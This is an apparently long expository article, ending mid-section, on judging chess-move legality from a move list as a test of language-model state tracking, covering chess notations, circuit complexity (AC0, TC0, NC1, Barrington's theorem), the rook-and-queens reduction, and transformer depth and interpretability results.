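# Judging whether a chess move is legal after a long game: tracking the board from the move list

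## What a legal move depends on and how games are written down

Chess players record a game as a list of moves. Anyone with a board can play the moves through and see where every piece stands at the end. A reader without a board has to work out the position from the text before judging whether a further move is legal. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) proposed this task as a test for language models, which are programs that learn to predict how a text continues. The task appealed to them because an experimenter can always compute the true position and compare it with the model's answer. It also interests theorists of parallel computation, because following a long game may require many steps that can only be done one after another.

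Suppose a game has lasted 300 plies (a ply is one move by one player), so each side has made 150 moves and it is White's turn. Is a8b7 legal? This notation gives the square a piece leaves, a8, in the far left corner from White's side, and the square it reaches, b7, one diagonal step away.

### What the answer depends on

Under the international chess federation's Laws of Chess, in effect from January 2023, a move is legal when it meets all the relevant requirements of nine articles (FIDE, 2022). Most of these requirements clearly do not apply to the move a8b7.

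The piece on a8 has to be white and able to step diagonally, so it must be a bishop, a queen or a king. It can't be a pawn, because a white pawn that reaches the far rank turns into another piece as part of the same move.

The squares between a move's start and end must be empty, unless the moving piece is a knight. The move a8b7 has no squares in between because a8 and b7 are adjacent. A longer move on the same diagonal, a8h1, would need the six squares from b7 to g2 to be empty.

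Whether a move is legal also depends on the target square. White may move to b7 if it is empty or holds a black piece, which White captures, but not if it holds a white piece.

No move may leave the mover's own king under attack, and this is the condition that can involve distant parts of the board. A piece that shields its king from an enemy rook, bishop or queen is pinned and may be unable to move. A piece on a8 cannot be pinned, because every line through a corner square ends there. But if White's king is already in check, a bishop or queen on a8 may go to b7 only if it captures the attacker there or blocks the attack. If the piece on a8 is the king itself, it may go to b7 only if no black piece attacks that square.

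Some moves also depend on special rights, which the positions of the pieces alone don't show. The text e1g1 might describe a rook sliding two squares or castling, where the king and a rook move together, provided neither has moved before. A pawn's diagonal step may be an en passant capture, which is available only on the ply immediately after an enemy pawn advances two squares. Neither right affects a8b7, though an automatic draw could have ended the game before White could play it.

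A reader can get one of these conditions right and another wrong. In an example from Toshniwal and colleagues, a model is given the moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, followed by f1, and must supply the square that the piece on f1 moves to. That piece is a bishop, which can legally move to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the model answers g1, it may have misidentified the piece, since bishops can't move sideways. If it answers g2, the move is diagonal, as a bishop's must be, but the model may have failed to track White's own pawn on that square.

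### A fixed check and a growing history

Once the position is known, checking a move doesn't get harder as the game goes on, because the board always has 64 squares. A program checks the source square, the target square and at most six squares between them. To test whether the king is safe, it makes the move on a copy of the board, then finds the first piece along each of the eight lines from the king and checks the squares, eight at most, from which a knight could attack.

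Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, describe a position with 75 labels. Each of the 64 squares has a label with 13 possible values (empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour), and the other 11 labels cover the side to move, castling, en passant and two move counters. The squares alone allow 13 to the power 64 arrangements, about 2 × 10^71, most of which no game could reach. Nobody could print a table of legal moves for all of them, but their number is constant. This matters in the theory below because a check of constant size adds nothing that grows with the length of the game.

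So the part of the work that grows with the length of the game is recovering the position. Even this is easy for an ordinary chess program, which keeps a board in memory and changes a few squares for each ply. The memory needed for the board stays constant, but finding the position after 300 plies takes 300 updates, each applied to the result of the one before.

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, processes the whole move list in parallel through a fixed number of layers. If it must answer at once, it cannot replay 300 plies one at a time, so it needs a shortcut. Whether one exists depends partly on what the players or their software wrote down for each move.

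### The same opening in three notations

For example, in a short opening from *PGN-Standard* (1994), the specification of a widely used file format for chess games, White advances the pawn in front of the king two squares, Black advances a pawn two squares on the c-file, and White brings out a knight.

| Notation | The three plies | What each move contains | What the reader has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
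| Source–target | e2e4 c7c5 g1f3 | square left, square reached | kind of piece, any capture |
| Annotated | Pe2e4 Pc7c5 Ng1f3 | kind of piece, square left, square reached | any capture |
| Standard | e4 c5 Nf3 | kind of piece, square reached, a mark for captures and checks | usually the square left |

None of the three gives the colour of the moving piece, but the reader can work it out by counting plies, since White makes every odd-numbered one.

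Rudolf Huber and Stefan Meyer-Kahlen designed the interface that made source–target notation common, for communication between a chess engine and the program that displays the board. Meyer-Kahlen's *UCI (=universal chess interface)* gives e1g1 as the form for White's short castling and e7e8q for a pawn that becomes a queen. A kind of piece appears only in the last letter of a promotion. To convey a position, the display program can send the starting position and the list of moves, which the engine plays on its internal board. That board already records which piece is on g1, so g1f3 doesn't need an N for knight. A reader without a board can also tell that g1f3 is a knight move, because only a knight moves one file across and two ranks up. Most moves reveal less about the piece. At ply 3, f1c4 must be a bishop move, because a bishop starts on f1 and nothing has touched that square since, but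 at ply 301 the same four characters might describe a queen move.

Annotated notation adds the piece's letter. FIDE accepts a long form of this kind on players' scoresheets but gives pawns no letter, so moves look like e2e4 and Ng1f3. Toshniwal and colleagues also write P for pawns. Leaving out the P loses no information as long as the other pieces always have their letters.

Players and published games mostly use standard notation, which names the piece and the square it reaches, so the reader must work out where the piece came from. In the example, White has knights on b1 and g1, and only the one on g1 can reach f3. When two pieces of the same kind could legally make the move, the writer adds a file letter or a rank digit, as in Nge2. This isn't needed if one of the pieces is pinned, which *PGN-Standard* illustrates with white knights on c3 and g1, both a jump away from an empty e2. If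 either knight could legally go there, the writer must distinguish Nce2 from Nge2. But if White's king is on e1, a black bishop is on b4 and d2 is empty, the bishop pins the knight on c3. Only the other knight can move to e2, so the correct text is Ne2. A reader who has lost track of the bishop cannot tell which knight moved, and a wrong guess leaves the wrong square empty for the rest of the game.

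Toshniwal and colleagues chose source–target notation for their experiments because it identifies the piece being moved by its starting square. A prompt that ends in f1 refers to one piece, whereas in standard notation a prompt that ends in B could refer to either of White's bishops.

None of the three lists contains the position itself. For that, chess software uses FEN, short for Forsyth–Edwards Notation. Steven Edwards extended a system that David Forsyth, a Scottish newspaper journalist, had devised in the nineteenth century. After the three plies above, the FEN is:

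`rnbqkbnr/pp1ppppp/8/2p5/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2`

The first field lists the board from Black's back rank to White's, with capital letters for white pieces, small letters for black ones and digits for runs of empty squares. The 1 in pp1ppppp is the gap that Black's pawn left on c7, and 2p5 puts that pawn on c5. The 1 in the last group is g1, which the knight has vacated. The b after the board means that Black is to move, and KQkq means that both sides still have both castling rights. The dash is the en passant field. One ply earlier it contained c6, the square Black's pawn had just passed over, even though no white pawn could capture there. The last two fields show that one ply has passed since the last pawn move or capture and that the game is on its second full move.

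Anyone with the FEN can judge whether a single move is legal without the move list. The FEN leaves out earlier positions, which matter for draws by repetition. Walker and Lyons also leave earlier positions out of their 75 labels.

### What fixed depth can compute

Complexity theorists use circuits to study the kind of shortcut a transformer would need. A circuit is a network of gates that each take in some bits and output one. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates at the same level can work at the same time, so depth corresponds to the number of steps that have to happen one after another. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so to describe how hard a problem is, theorists take a family of circuits, one for each length, and ask how size and depth grow as the inputs get longer.

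In the class **AC0**, circuits have a fixed depth, their size grows no faster than some power of the input length, and their AND and OR gates can have any number of inputs. The question "Has any move in this game named b7?" is in AC0. For a game of 300 plies, a small group of gates tests each ply, and a single OR gate combines the 300 results. For a game of 3,000 plies, the OR gate has more inputs, but the circuit is no deeper.

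**TC0** adds threshold gates, which output 1 when at least a set number of their inputs are 1, so its circuits can count. A threshold gate can decide in one step whether more than half of the plies end on a light square. This is a majority vote, which AC0 circuits cannot compute, as was proved in the 1980s. Counting is enough to solve some problems that seem to require following events in order, so a long history does not by itself make a problem hard. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) mentions a room with one light switch that someone flips repeatedly. To tell whether the light is on at the end, it is enough to know whether the number of flips is odd.

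In **NC1** each gate has at most two inputs, and depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. The standard example is a series of swaps. Five balls lie in five places, and a text lists swaps to make in order, such as the balls in places 1 and 3, then those in places 3 and 5. The order matters because the ball that began in place 1 ends up in place 5 after these two swaps, but in place 3 if the swaps are reversed.

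However, it is faster to combine the swaps in pairs than to follow the balls step by step. The first round combines the first swap with the second into one net rearrangement, and at the same time the third with the fourth, and so on. Each later round combines the previous round's results in pairs, until one rearrangement is left. This balanced tree needs three rounds for 8 swaps, nine for 300 and twelve for 3,000. Each combination takes a small, constant amount of work, because five balls have only 120 possible arrangements. The number of rounds still grows slowly with the number of swaps, and no one has found a way to keep it fixed without making the circuit enormous.

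Each of these classes contains the one before, and the largest is NC1. Merrill and colleagues rely on a result David Barrington published in 1989, which implies that permutation composition (working out the net effect of a sequence of rearrangements) is NC1-complete for five objects. This means that very simple circuits can translate any problem in NC1 into it. If TC0 circuits could solve the five-ball problem, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

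### Why transformers fall within TC0

In each layer of a transformer, every position in the text computes weights for the positions it can draw on, takes a weighted average of their contents, and passes the result through a small network of fixed size. A text of n symbols needs at most about n² weights per layer, so the circuit's size stays polynomial. Only the averaging combines a number of values that grows with the text. Threshold gates can add up to n numbers at fixed depth if each number has few enough bits, and the usual assumption is that the number of bits grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. Each layer then has fixed depth, so a twelve-layer transformer has the same depth whether the game lasts 30 plies or 30,000. Merrill and Sabharwal proved this bound in 2023, and the 2024 paper extends it to several designs that process text with a running state and had seemed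 better suited to tracking the board.

The bound applies to a transformer that answers in one pass. If the model first writes out intermediate results, it runs through its layers again for each symbol, so the chain of dependent steps gets longer as it writes more.

The bound also describes what happens as texts get longer. If TC0 and NC1 are different, it rules out a single depth that works for composition at every length. It does not show that a particular transformer must fail on games of 300 plies. The balanced tree for 300 swaps has nine rounds, and a network with enough layers might carry them out if training led it to that method.

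The classes are conjectured to be different. Merrill and colleagues call this conjecture widely held, but note that nobody has shown unconditionally that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0. It was still unproved in January 2026, when *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) listed composition problems like the one with the balls among the natural candidates for separating the classes. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) described proving strong lower bounds against general TC0 circuits as a central open problem, and added that known methods fall short even for circuits of depth three.

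Statements like these now need a date, and TC0 ≠ NC1 appears to have still been open in early December 2026. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been a target since the late 1970s. That theorem concerns circuits that add and multiply and does not settle whether threshold gates can do composition at fixed depth.

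### Two descriptions of the same task

Suppose the last ply involving a8 before a8b7 was White's c8a8. Only a rook or a queen can make that move, and a8b7 may be legal if the piece is a queen, but not if it is a rook. To find out which it is, the reader looks for the ply that brought the piece to c8 and finds c1c8, which also fits either piece. The piece's previous move might be a1c1, in which case it is the rook that started on a1, provided no earlier ply involves that square. Or the previous move might be d1c1, in which case it is White's original queen, provided no earlier ply involves d1. The two histories differ only in their first move, and after 300 plies a piece's history could contain many more than three moves.

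The task can be described as composing permutations. Each ply rearranges the board, and the position is the combined result of every ply so far. For example, what stands on a8 may depend on what stood on c8, which may depend on what stood on c1. Merrill and colleagues define chess tracking as taking a starting position and a list of source–target moves and producing the final board. They prove that some games can be constructed so that finding the final board requires composing permutations.

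The other description is a last-write lookup. Each ply overwrites the squares written in it, emptying the source and placing a piece on the target. To learn what stands on a8, the reader finds the most recent ply that includes a8 and ignores earlier ones. If that ply is Qc8a8, a queen is on a8 and no further lookup is needed. Castling and en passant need extra care because they also change squares that are not written in the move.

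With bare squares, the same lookup returns only "whatever was on c8". Standard notation lies somewhere between, since Qa8 identifies the piece on a8 but does not directly show which square it left. Merrill and colleagues restrict their hardness result to source–target notation and note in a footnote that standard notation "may make state tracking easier". Even with bare squares, the way a piece moves can help identify it. If the piece that played c8a8 had reached c1 from b2, one diagonal step away, it could not have been a rook, and a reader would not need to trace it back further.

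## A rook and four queens: when tracking pieces means composing permutations

When pieces move only along ranks and files, a rook and a queen produce the same text, because there are no diagonal moves to rule out a rook. To know which of them is on a8, a reader has to work out where each one has been. Merrill and colleagues base their proof on such a game. Black has a rook and four queens side by side on the far rank, and they keep changing places while White's king steps back and forth, so following them is the same task as following the five balls.

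### What five objects can compute

Mathematicians call the set of all 120 rearrangements of five objects S5. Doing two rearrangements in a row has the same effect as doing a single one, and every rearrangement can be undone by a rearrangement in the set. A collection of operations with these properties is a group, and its word problem is to find the net effect of applying a list of its members in order.

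The balanced tree already shows that the word problem for S5 lies in NC1. Barrington's theorem shows the converse, that five objects are enough to carry out any computation in NC1. Few people expected this; in 1983 Borodin, Dolev, Fich and Paul had conjectured that a machine with constant-size memory would need an exponentially long program to take a majority vote. Barrington's doctoral thesis, *Bounded Width Branching Programs* (1986), explains the intuition behind the conjecture with a chimpanzee that knows a fixed number of symbols. It looks at one black or white square of a tape at a time and follows a list of instructions, such as changing symbol a to symbol b if the square is black. The chimpanzee can't count, so it seemed unable to tell whether most squares are black. Barrington proved that five symbols and a list of polynomial length are enough for this and for every other problem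 in NC1.

The lecture notes *Boolean Formulas, NC1, and M-Programs* (Barrington and Maciel, 2000) give the proof in full. In it, a list of instructions represents a true-or-false statement. Each instruction reads one input bit and rearranges five objects in one of two ways, depending on the bit. The list ends with every object back where it began if the statement is false, and with every object moved to the next place, the last going from place 5 to place 1, if the statement is true. This second rearrangement is called a five-cycle.

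For a statement that consists of a single input bit, one instruction does this. To negate a statement, they add the reverse cycle at the end, so that the objects now move when the statement is false and stay put when it is true. The difficult case is "p and q". Let A be the cycle just described, and let B be a second five-cycle, which takes an object from place 1 to 3, then to 5, 4, 2 and back to 1 if someone repeats it. The list for "p and q" has four parts:

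1. Do A if p is true.
2. Do B if q is true.
3. Undo A if p is true.
4. Undo B if q is true.

If p is false, only the parts with B can move anything, and they cancel. If q is false, the parts with A cancel. If both are true, nothing cancels, because B comes between A and its reversal. The object that began in place 1 goes to place 2, back to 1, then to 5 and finally to 3. Tracing the other four the same way gives another five-cycle, from 1 to 3, 2, 5, 4 and back to 1. Renaming the places turns any five-cycle into any other, so the result can be used in the next "and". "Or" needs nothing new, since "p or q" means that p and q are not both false.

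Each level of gates makes the list at most four times as long, so a formula of depth d needs at most 4^d instructions. In NC1 the depth is at most c log₂ n for some constant c, so the list has at most 4^(c log₂ n) = n^(2c) instructions, which is polynomial in n.

With three objects the method fails. The four-part combination can then produce only the two rotations of all three objects, or no change. Rotations of three objects give the same result in either order, so everything cancels at the next "and". With four objects, everything cancels one level later. Groups in which repeated combinations eventually all cancel are called solvable. Among the groups made up of all rearrangements of a set of objects, S5, the group for five objects, is the smallest that is not solvable.

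### A swap in twelve plies

To turn S5 into chess, Merrill and colleagues need a way to exchange two of Black's pieces without changing anything else. The shuffling starts from this position:

`rqqqq3/8/8/8/8/8/PP6/K6k b - - 0 1`

Black has a rook on a8, queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8, and a king on h1. White has only a king on a1 and pawns on a2 and b2. It is Black's turn. An ordinary game could reach this position, with Black promoting at least three pawns to queens.

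The players exchange the pieces on a8 and c8 by playing a8a7 a1b1 c8c6 b1a1 a7c7 a1b1 c6a6 b1a1 c7c8 a1b1 a6a8 b1a1. Here are the twelve plies, with the rook starting on a8:

| Black's move | Squares that must be empty | Rook now on | Queen now on | White's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a8a7 | a7 | a7 | c8 | a1b1 |
| c8c6 | c7, c6 | a7 | c6 | b1a1 |
| a7c7 | b7, c7 | c7 | c6 | a1b1 |
| c6a6 | b6, a6 | c7 | a6 | b1a1 |
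| c7c8 | c8 | c8 | a6 | a1b1 |
| a6a8 | a7, a8 | c8 | a8 | b1a1 |

The swap depends on the empty squares below the back rank. The queen on b8, which never moves, stands between the two pieces on the eighth rank, and even without it they could not pass each other there. So the rook moves down to the seventh rank and the other queen moves down to the sixth. Each then crosses along its own rank and moves back up the other's original file.

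The same pattern works for any two of the five files. To exchange b8 and e8, Black plays b8b7, e8e6, b7e7, e6b6, e7e8 and b6b8. Other pieces on the eighth rank don't block these moves, because all the sideways movement happens on the sixth and seventh ranks.

Black moves only along ranks and files, as both a rook and a queen can, so the twelve plies are legal whether the rook began on a8, on c8 or elsewhere in the row. This hides the rook from the reader, and it also lets the writer produce the game without solving the problem it is meant to encode. If the pattern included a diagonal move, the writer would have to know where the rook was and choose a different route whenever the rook had to make that move.

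White must move after each of Black's moves, so the king steps back and forth between a1 and b1, which disturbs nothing else on the board. It is always safe on those squares. Pawns block the a-file, the b-file and the long diagonal to a1. The remaining diagonal, to b1, runs through c2, d3, e4, f5, g6 and h7, and none of Black's five pieces reaches it because they stay on the first five files and the top three ranks. After six moves the king is back on a1 and it is Black's turn, so the next swap can begin.

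### From a list of rearrangements to a game

Any rearrangement of five objects can be made with at most four swaps, so it takes at most 48 plies. Merrill and colleagues fix one sequence of plies for each of the 120 rearrangements. To translate a list of rearrangements into a game, they replace each rearrangement with its sequence and join the sequences.

The translation must be too simple to do any of the tracking itself. One way to ensure this is to make every sequence exactly 48 plies long. The four plies a8a7 a1b1 a7a8 b1a1 change nothing, so they can pad shorter sequences. Each ply then depends on only one item of the original list, and a circuit can write all the plies in parallel by looking them up in a fixed table. Circuits in which each output depends on a constant number of inputs form the class NC0, which is even weaker than AC0.

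The proof uses a version of the S5 problem in which the only question is whether the first object returns to the first place. In chess terms, the question is whether the rook is back on a8. Checking the rook is enough, even though the four queens look alike, because in Barrington's construction the objects either all end up where they began or all end up somewhere else.

If a fixed-depth circuit could find the final board of every game in source–target notation, it could therefore solve the word problem for S5, and so every problem in NC1. Merrill and colleagues set aside the draw rules and assume that the game continues however often a position recurs. Every move in these games is otherwise legal.

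These games are still not hard to follow for someone who reads from the beginning. The reader can keep a finger on the rook's square and follow the rook whenever a move starts there. Between swaps, as with the chimpanzee's five symbols, there are only five possibilities, and the reader just has to remember which square the rook is on.

### Whether a8b7 is legal

Merrill and colleagues study the problem of computing the final board. Judging whether a move is legal requires only a yes or a no, but a short derivation from their proof shows that it is no easier.

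Take any game built as above and suppose that Black now wants to play a8b7. (In the example of the previous section it was White's piece on a8.) A queen can make this diagonal step and a rook can't. The remaining conditions hold after every such game:

- Each sequence has an even number of plies, so it is Black's turn.
- All five pieces have returned to the eighth rank, so a8 holds a black piece and b7 is empty. No squares lie between the two.
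- Black's king is safe on h1 before and after the move, because White's king and two unmoved pawns attack nothing near it.
- Neither castling nor en passant is involved, and the game is still going on, given that the proof sets the draw rules aside.

So a8b7 is legal exactly when the rook is not on a8. A circuit that could determine whether this one move is legal after every such game could also determine whether the rook had returned to a8, if its output were reversed. Judging legality is therefore as hard as any problem in NC1. The move a8a7 would not work here, since a rook and a queen can both make it.

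In the conference version of the paper, Merrill and colleagues come close to asking the same question. They require a special "null state" as the output if any move in the list is illegal, so adding a8b7 to the end of the list and checking for the null state shows whether that move is legal.

A small game shows how the construction works. For two input bits p and q, Barrington's list for "p and q" has four instructions. Each becomes 48 plies, which carry out a five-cycle if the bit it reads is 1 and shuffle a piece back and forth if it is 0. After these 192 plies, a8b7 is legal only if both bits are 1. In that case the rook has gone from a8 to b8, back to a8, then to e8 and c8, and a queen is on a8. With any other values of p and q, the rook ends on a8. A formula with two levels of "and" would take up to 16 instructions and 768 plies.

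If TC0 and NC1 are different, no transformer that answers in one pass can judge a8b7 correctly after every game of this kind, however long. This limit applies to the worst case. If the rearrangements are random, the rook is equally likely to be on any of the five squares, so always answering "legal" will still be right about 80 per cent of the time.

The construction also needs many plies for each swap. A 300-ply shuffle contains only 25 swaps, which a balanced tree can combine in five rounds instead of the nine needed for 300 swaps.

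### Combining moves in pairs

The remaining step in proving that chess tracking is NC1-complete is to show that it is no harder than NC1. The tree that combines swaps of balls also works for moves on a chessboard. Without knowing which piece moved, we can write a ply in source–target notation as a table with 64 entries, one for each square. Each entry is the square whose previous contents are now there, or "empty" if the ply vacated the square. For c8a8, the entry for a8 is c8, the entry for c8 is "empty", and the entry for every other square is the square itself.

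Two tables combine into one. If F is the table for the earlier ply and G the table for the later one, the table H for both is

H(s) = F(G(s)),

with "empty" staying empty. In words: to find out where the contents of square s came from, look up s in the later table, then look up the result in the earlier one. Black's first and third moves in the swap were a8a7 and a7c7. In the table for both, the entry for c7 is a8, while a7 and a8 are empty. The table leaves a7 out as a source, because the piece only passed through it.

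A circuit can do all 64 lookups at once, and every level of the tree takes the same amount of work. One table covers a whole 300-ply game after nine rounds. Its entry for a8 is the square where the piece on a8 began, and the starting position shows what that piece was.

These tables cover ordinary moves and captures, and the moves in the list are assumed to be legal. A promotion needs an entry that names the new piece. Castling and en passant don't fit the simple table, because they depend on which piece is moving and change additional squares. But there are finitely many chess positions, even counting castling and en passant rights, and each ply maps every position to another position or to the null state. Barrington and Maciel show that a tree of this kind can combine maps on any fixed finite set, with a constant amount of work at each step. If one lists every chess position, that constant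 is absurdly large, but it doesn't grow with the length of the game. The full task is therefore in NC1.

A transformer can use the same method if it has more layers for longer games. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove this for all regular languages, the sets of texts that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise in one reading. The shuffles that end with the rook on a8 form such a set. One of their designs repeats a block of eight layers once per round and finishes with nine more. For a list of 300 symbols, one per ply, this makes 81 layers. If every layer may have its own weights, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for n symbols, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is 41 layers for 300 symbols, and the same 41 would be enough for up to 512.

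The formula can also be used to estimate how long a text a given model could handle. Merrill and Sabharwal state that 32 layers, the depth of some models with about seven billion parameters, suffice for texts of 107 symbols, and that 80 layers suffice for about 440,000. These figures seem to leave out the formula's rounding, which lowers the guaranteed lengths to 64 and 262,144 symbols, respectively. Either way, the length grows exponentially with depth, so a model with a few dozen more layers can handle lists thousands of times as long.

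Widening the model or having it write out a few intermediate steps helps much less than adding layers. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the length of the text, or if it writes a logarithmic number of intermediate symbols before it answers. Adding a logarithmic number of layers lets it solve more problems than writing the same number of steps, unless the complexity classes turn out to be equal.

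### What trained networks learn

These theorems concern which weights exist, but training might not find them. Merrill and colleagues therefore trained small networks on the group A5, the 60 rearrangements in S5 that take an even number of swaps. Its word problem is also NC1-complete. The network reads a list of rearrangements, each written as one symbol, and must output the net effect so far after every symbol. For each list length and network type, they looked for the smallest number of layers that reached more than 90 per cent accuracy on whole lists.

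They compared five types:

| Type of network | How it processes the list | Layers needed on A5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (RNN) | updates a memory after each symbol, with a non-linear step every time | one at every length tested |
| IDS4 | updates a running state with a matrix that depends fully on the current symbol | one at every length tested |
| S4 | updates a running state in the same linear way at each step | more as lists get longer |
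| Mamba | lets the symbol influence the update, but in a restricted form | more as lists get longer |
| Transformer | processes all symbols in parallel | more as lists get longer, and at least as many as S4 or Mamba |

The result fits the theory. As a control, Merrill and colleagues also tested A4 × Z5, another group with 60 members in which order matters. This group is solvable, so TC0 circuits can handle its word problem at fixed depth, but the transformers, S4 and Mamba still needed more layers for longer lists. Perhaps these networks can't express the fixed-depth solution, or perhaps training doesn't find it. Either way, finding that networks need more layers for longer lists isn't enough to show that a problem lies outside TC0.

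Merrill and Sabharwal later measured the relation between depth and length more closely. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million lists from A5, with lengths up to 1,024, and recorded how far into a list each model stayed at least 95 per cent accurate. Taking the best of several training runs at each size, they found that the required depth d for n rearrangements was close to

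d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8.

The line explains most of the variation (r² = 0.93). By this formula, 100 rearrangements require about 16 layers and 300 require about 24, the number in the deepest model they trained. Doubling the length requires nearly five more layers, slightly more than the four in their construction for networks whose layers have separate weights.

Making the networks wider helped far less. With six layers, each doubling of the width added only about seven rearrangements to the length a model could handle. A network 1,024 units wide reached about 30. If the trend continued, six layers would need a width of roughly 2 × 10^14 to reach 300, which is too large to build. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which gives another logarithmic-depth construction, suggests, based on these experiments, that training may require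 logarithmic depth for some tasks of this kind.

These accuracy figures don't show what the networks do internally. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied the internal workings of transformers trained to compose rearrangements of three or five objects. Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. They generated a million lists of 100 rearrangements each, used 90 per cent of them for training, and had the model output the arrangement after every step.

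They considered several methods that a transformer might use. It could follow the list one item per layer, but the models have far fewer layers than the list's 100 items. It could also work like the balanced tree. After one round, each place in the list would hold the net effect of the last two items, after two rounds the last four, and after three the last eight. Seven rounds would cover all 100.

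To tell these apart, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a list so that the model gave a different final answer. They then copied internal activity from the original run back into part of the network and checked whether the original answer returned. In early layers, restoring the activity at the beginning of the list brought it back. In deeper layers, they had to restore longer stretches, because the information had moved to later places in the list. The stretch grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer, as it would in a balanced tree. In a second test, they used simple classifiers to read the final arrangement from each layer's activity, and accuracy also rose roughly exponentially with depth.

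Some of the models first computed, in a few early layers, whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which a transformer can do by counting. This rules out half of the possible arrangements, and the models narrowed down the other half by a process resembling the tree. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step tracking in any model. They also found no model using a fully parallel shortcut for three objects, although one exists that only requires keeping count of the swaps and the three-way rotations.

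Knowing whether the number of swaps is odd or even does not help locate the rook. The rook is on a8 in 12 of the 60 arrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, and in 12 of the 60 that an odd number can produce. A model that had learned only this shortcut would do no better on a8b7 than one that ignored the moves.

Which method a model learned depended partly on chance, and sometimes changing the order of the training examples changed the method. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods. Pythia models tended to learn the tree alone if they had first been trained on text, and the odd-or-even method if they started from random weights. Training a model first to predict only whether the number of swaps was odd or even made it more likely to learn the odd-or-even method.

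The choice affected how accurate the models were on longer lists. Both kinds were almost perfect up to a certain length, usually close to the 100 items seen in training, and then their accuracy fell steeply. Models that used the tree alone generally stayed accurate on longer lists, but even these had not learned a method that worked at every length. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same mechanisms for other tasks that require tracking a changing situation.

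## The same moves with piece letters: looking up the last move on each square

Adding a letter to each ply makes the rook easy to find. If it starts on a8 and the players exchange the pieces on a8 and c8, the game in annotated notation is:

`Ra8a7 Ka1b1 Qc8c6 Kb1a1 Ra7c7 Ka1b1 Qc6a6 Kb1a1 Rc7c8 Ka1b1 Qa6a8 Kb1a1`

If the rook starts on c8, the squares stay the same but the letters change:

`Qa8a7 Ka1b1 Rc8c6 Kb1a1 Qa7c7 Ka1b1 Rc6a6 Kb1a1 Qc7c8 Ka1b1 Ra6a8 Kb1a1`

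A reader can tell what stands on a8 by reading back from the end of the game to the last ply that names a8. In both games this is the eleventh ply, which is Qa6a8 in the first and Ra6a8 in the second. Black can therefore move from a8 to b7 after the first game but not after the second. The number of earlier swaps doesn't affect the answer.

With piece letters, the writer of the move list tracks the board instead of the reader. A player with a board sees which piece is moving and can write its letter without extra work. The translation in the S5 proof can't supply the letters, because it looks up each rearrangement in a fixed table, and whether a6a8 needs a Q or an R depends on all the swaps before it. In general, adding the missing letters to a list of bare squares is as hard as finding the final board, because the letter on the last move to a8 shows which piece is there.

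### The rule for one square

To find what stands on a square, look for the last ply that names it.

- If the piece left the square on that ply, the square is empty.
- If the piece arrived there, the square holds the piece given by the letter, in the colour of the side that moved.
- If no ply names the square, it holds whatever it held at the start.

A promotion such as Pe7e8q has two piece letters, and the last one shows which piece ends up on e8. Captures need no special treatment, because the arriving piece replaces whatever was there.

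In the first of the two games above, the rule gives these results:

| Square | Last ply that names it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| a8 | ply 11, Qa6a8 | black queen |
| c8 | ply 9, Rc7c8 | black rook |
| a7 | ply 5, Ra7c7 | empty |
| c6 | ply 7, Qc6a6 | empty |
| a1 | ply 12, Kb1a1 | white king |
| b8 | none | black queen, as at the start |

The rule works because a move written with its piece letter determines what is on its start and destination squares afterward, whatever was there before. Castling and en passant need a few extra cases.

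### Sixty-four lookups and a fixed check

A circuit can apply the rule to every square at the same time. Take a game of n plies, a square s and one of the 13 possible contents v, which include "empty". The square holds v at the end if, for some ply i,

(ply i puts v on s) AND (none of the plies i + 1, …, n names s),

or if no ply names s and it held v at the start. One AND gate tests this condition for each i, and one OR gate combines the results. For 300 plies, 64 squares and 13 contents, this takes about 250,000 AND gates. The depth is the same for every n and the circuit never has to count, so the task is in AC0.

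The colour of the piece depends on whether the ply's number is odd or even, so it matters how the moves are encoded. If every ply is padded to the same number of characters, the circuit's designer knows which inputs belong to ply 37 and can build in that White played it. If plies vary in length, the circuit may first have to count the plies before each one. Threshold gates can do that, so the task still stays within TC0.

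Once the circuit has computed the contents of each of the 64 squares, it checks the new move with a fixed number of more gates. So judging one move after a legal game in annotated notation is also in AC0, again leaving aside castling and en passant for now.

A circuit can also check a whole game that may contain illegal moves. For each ply, a separate copy of the circuit finds the position just before it, using only the earlier plies, and tests whether the ply is legal there, including whether the written letter matches the piece on the starting square. All the copies run at once, and a final AND gate accepts the game if every ply passes. For 300 plies, the lookups take fewer than 40 million AND gates, and this number grows with the square of the game's length.

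The copies together reject any game with an illegal or mislabelled ply, even though each copy relies on letters that could be false. All the plies before the first such ply are legal and have the right letters, so the lookups find the true position and the test fails there. One failure is enough to reject the game, so the results of the later copies don't matter.

### Attention to the most recent match

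Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, and each head computes its own weights for how much one position in the text draws on another. The last-write lookup needs a head that picks out the most recent ply naming a given square. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) studies an idealised transformer with heads of this kind. Each head puts all its attention on the position with the highest score, and ties are broken by a fixed choice of the leftmost or rightmost position. With future masking, a position can only draw on those to its left, so the rightmost match is the most recent one.

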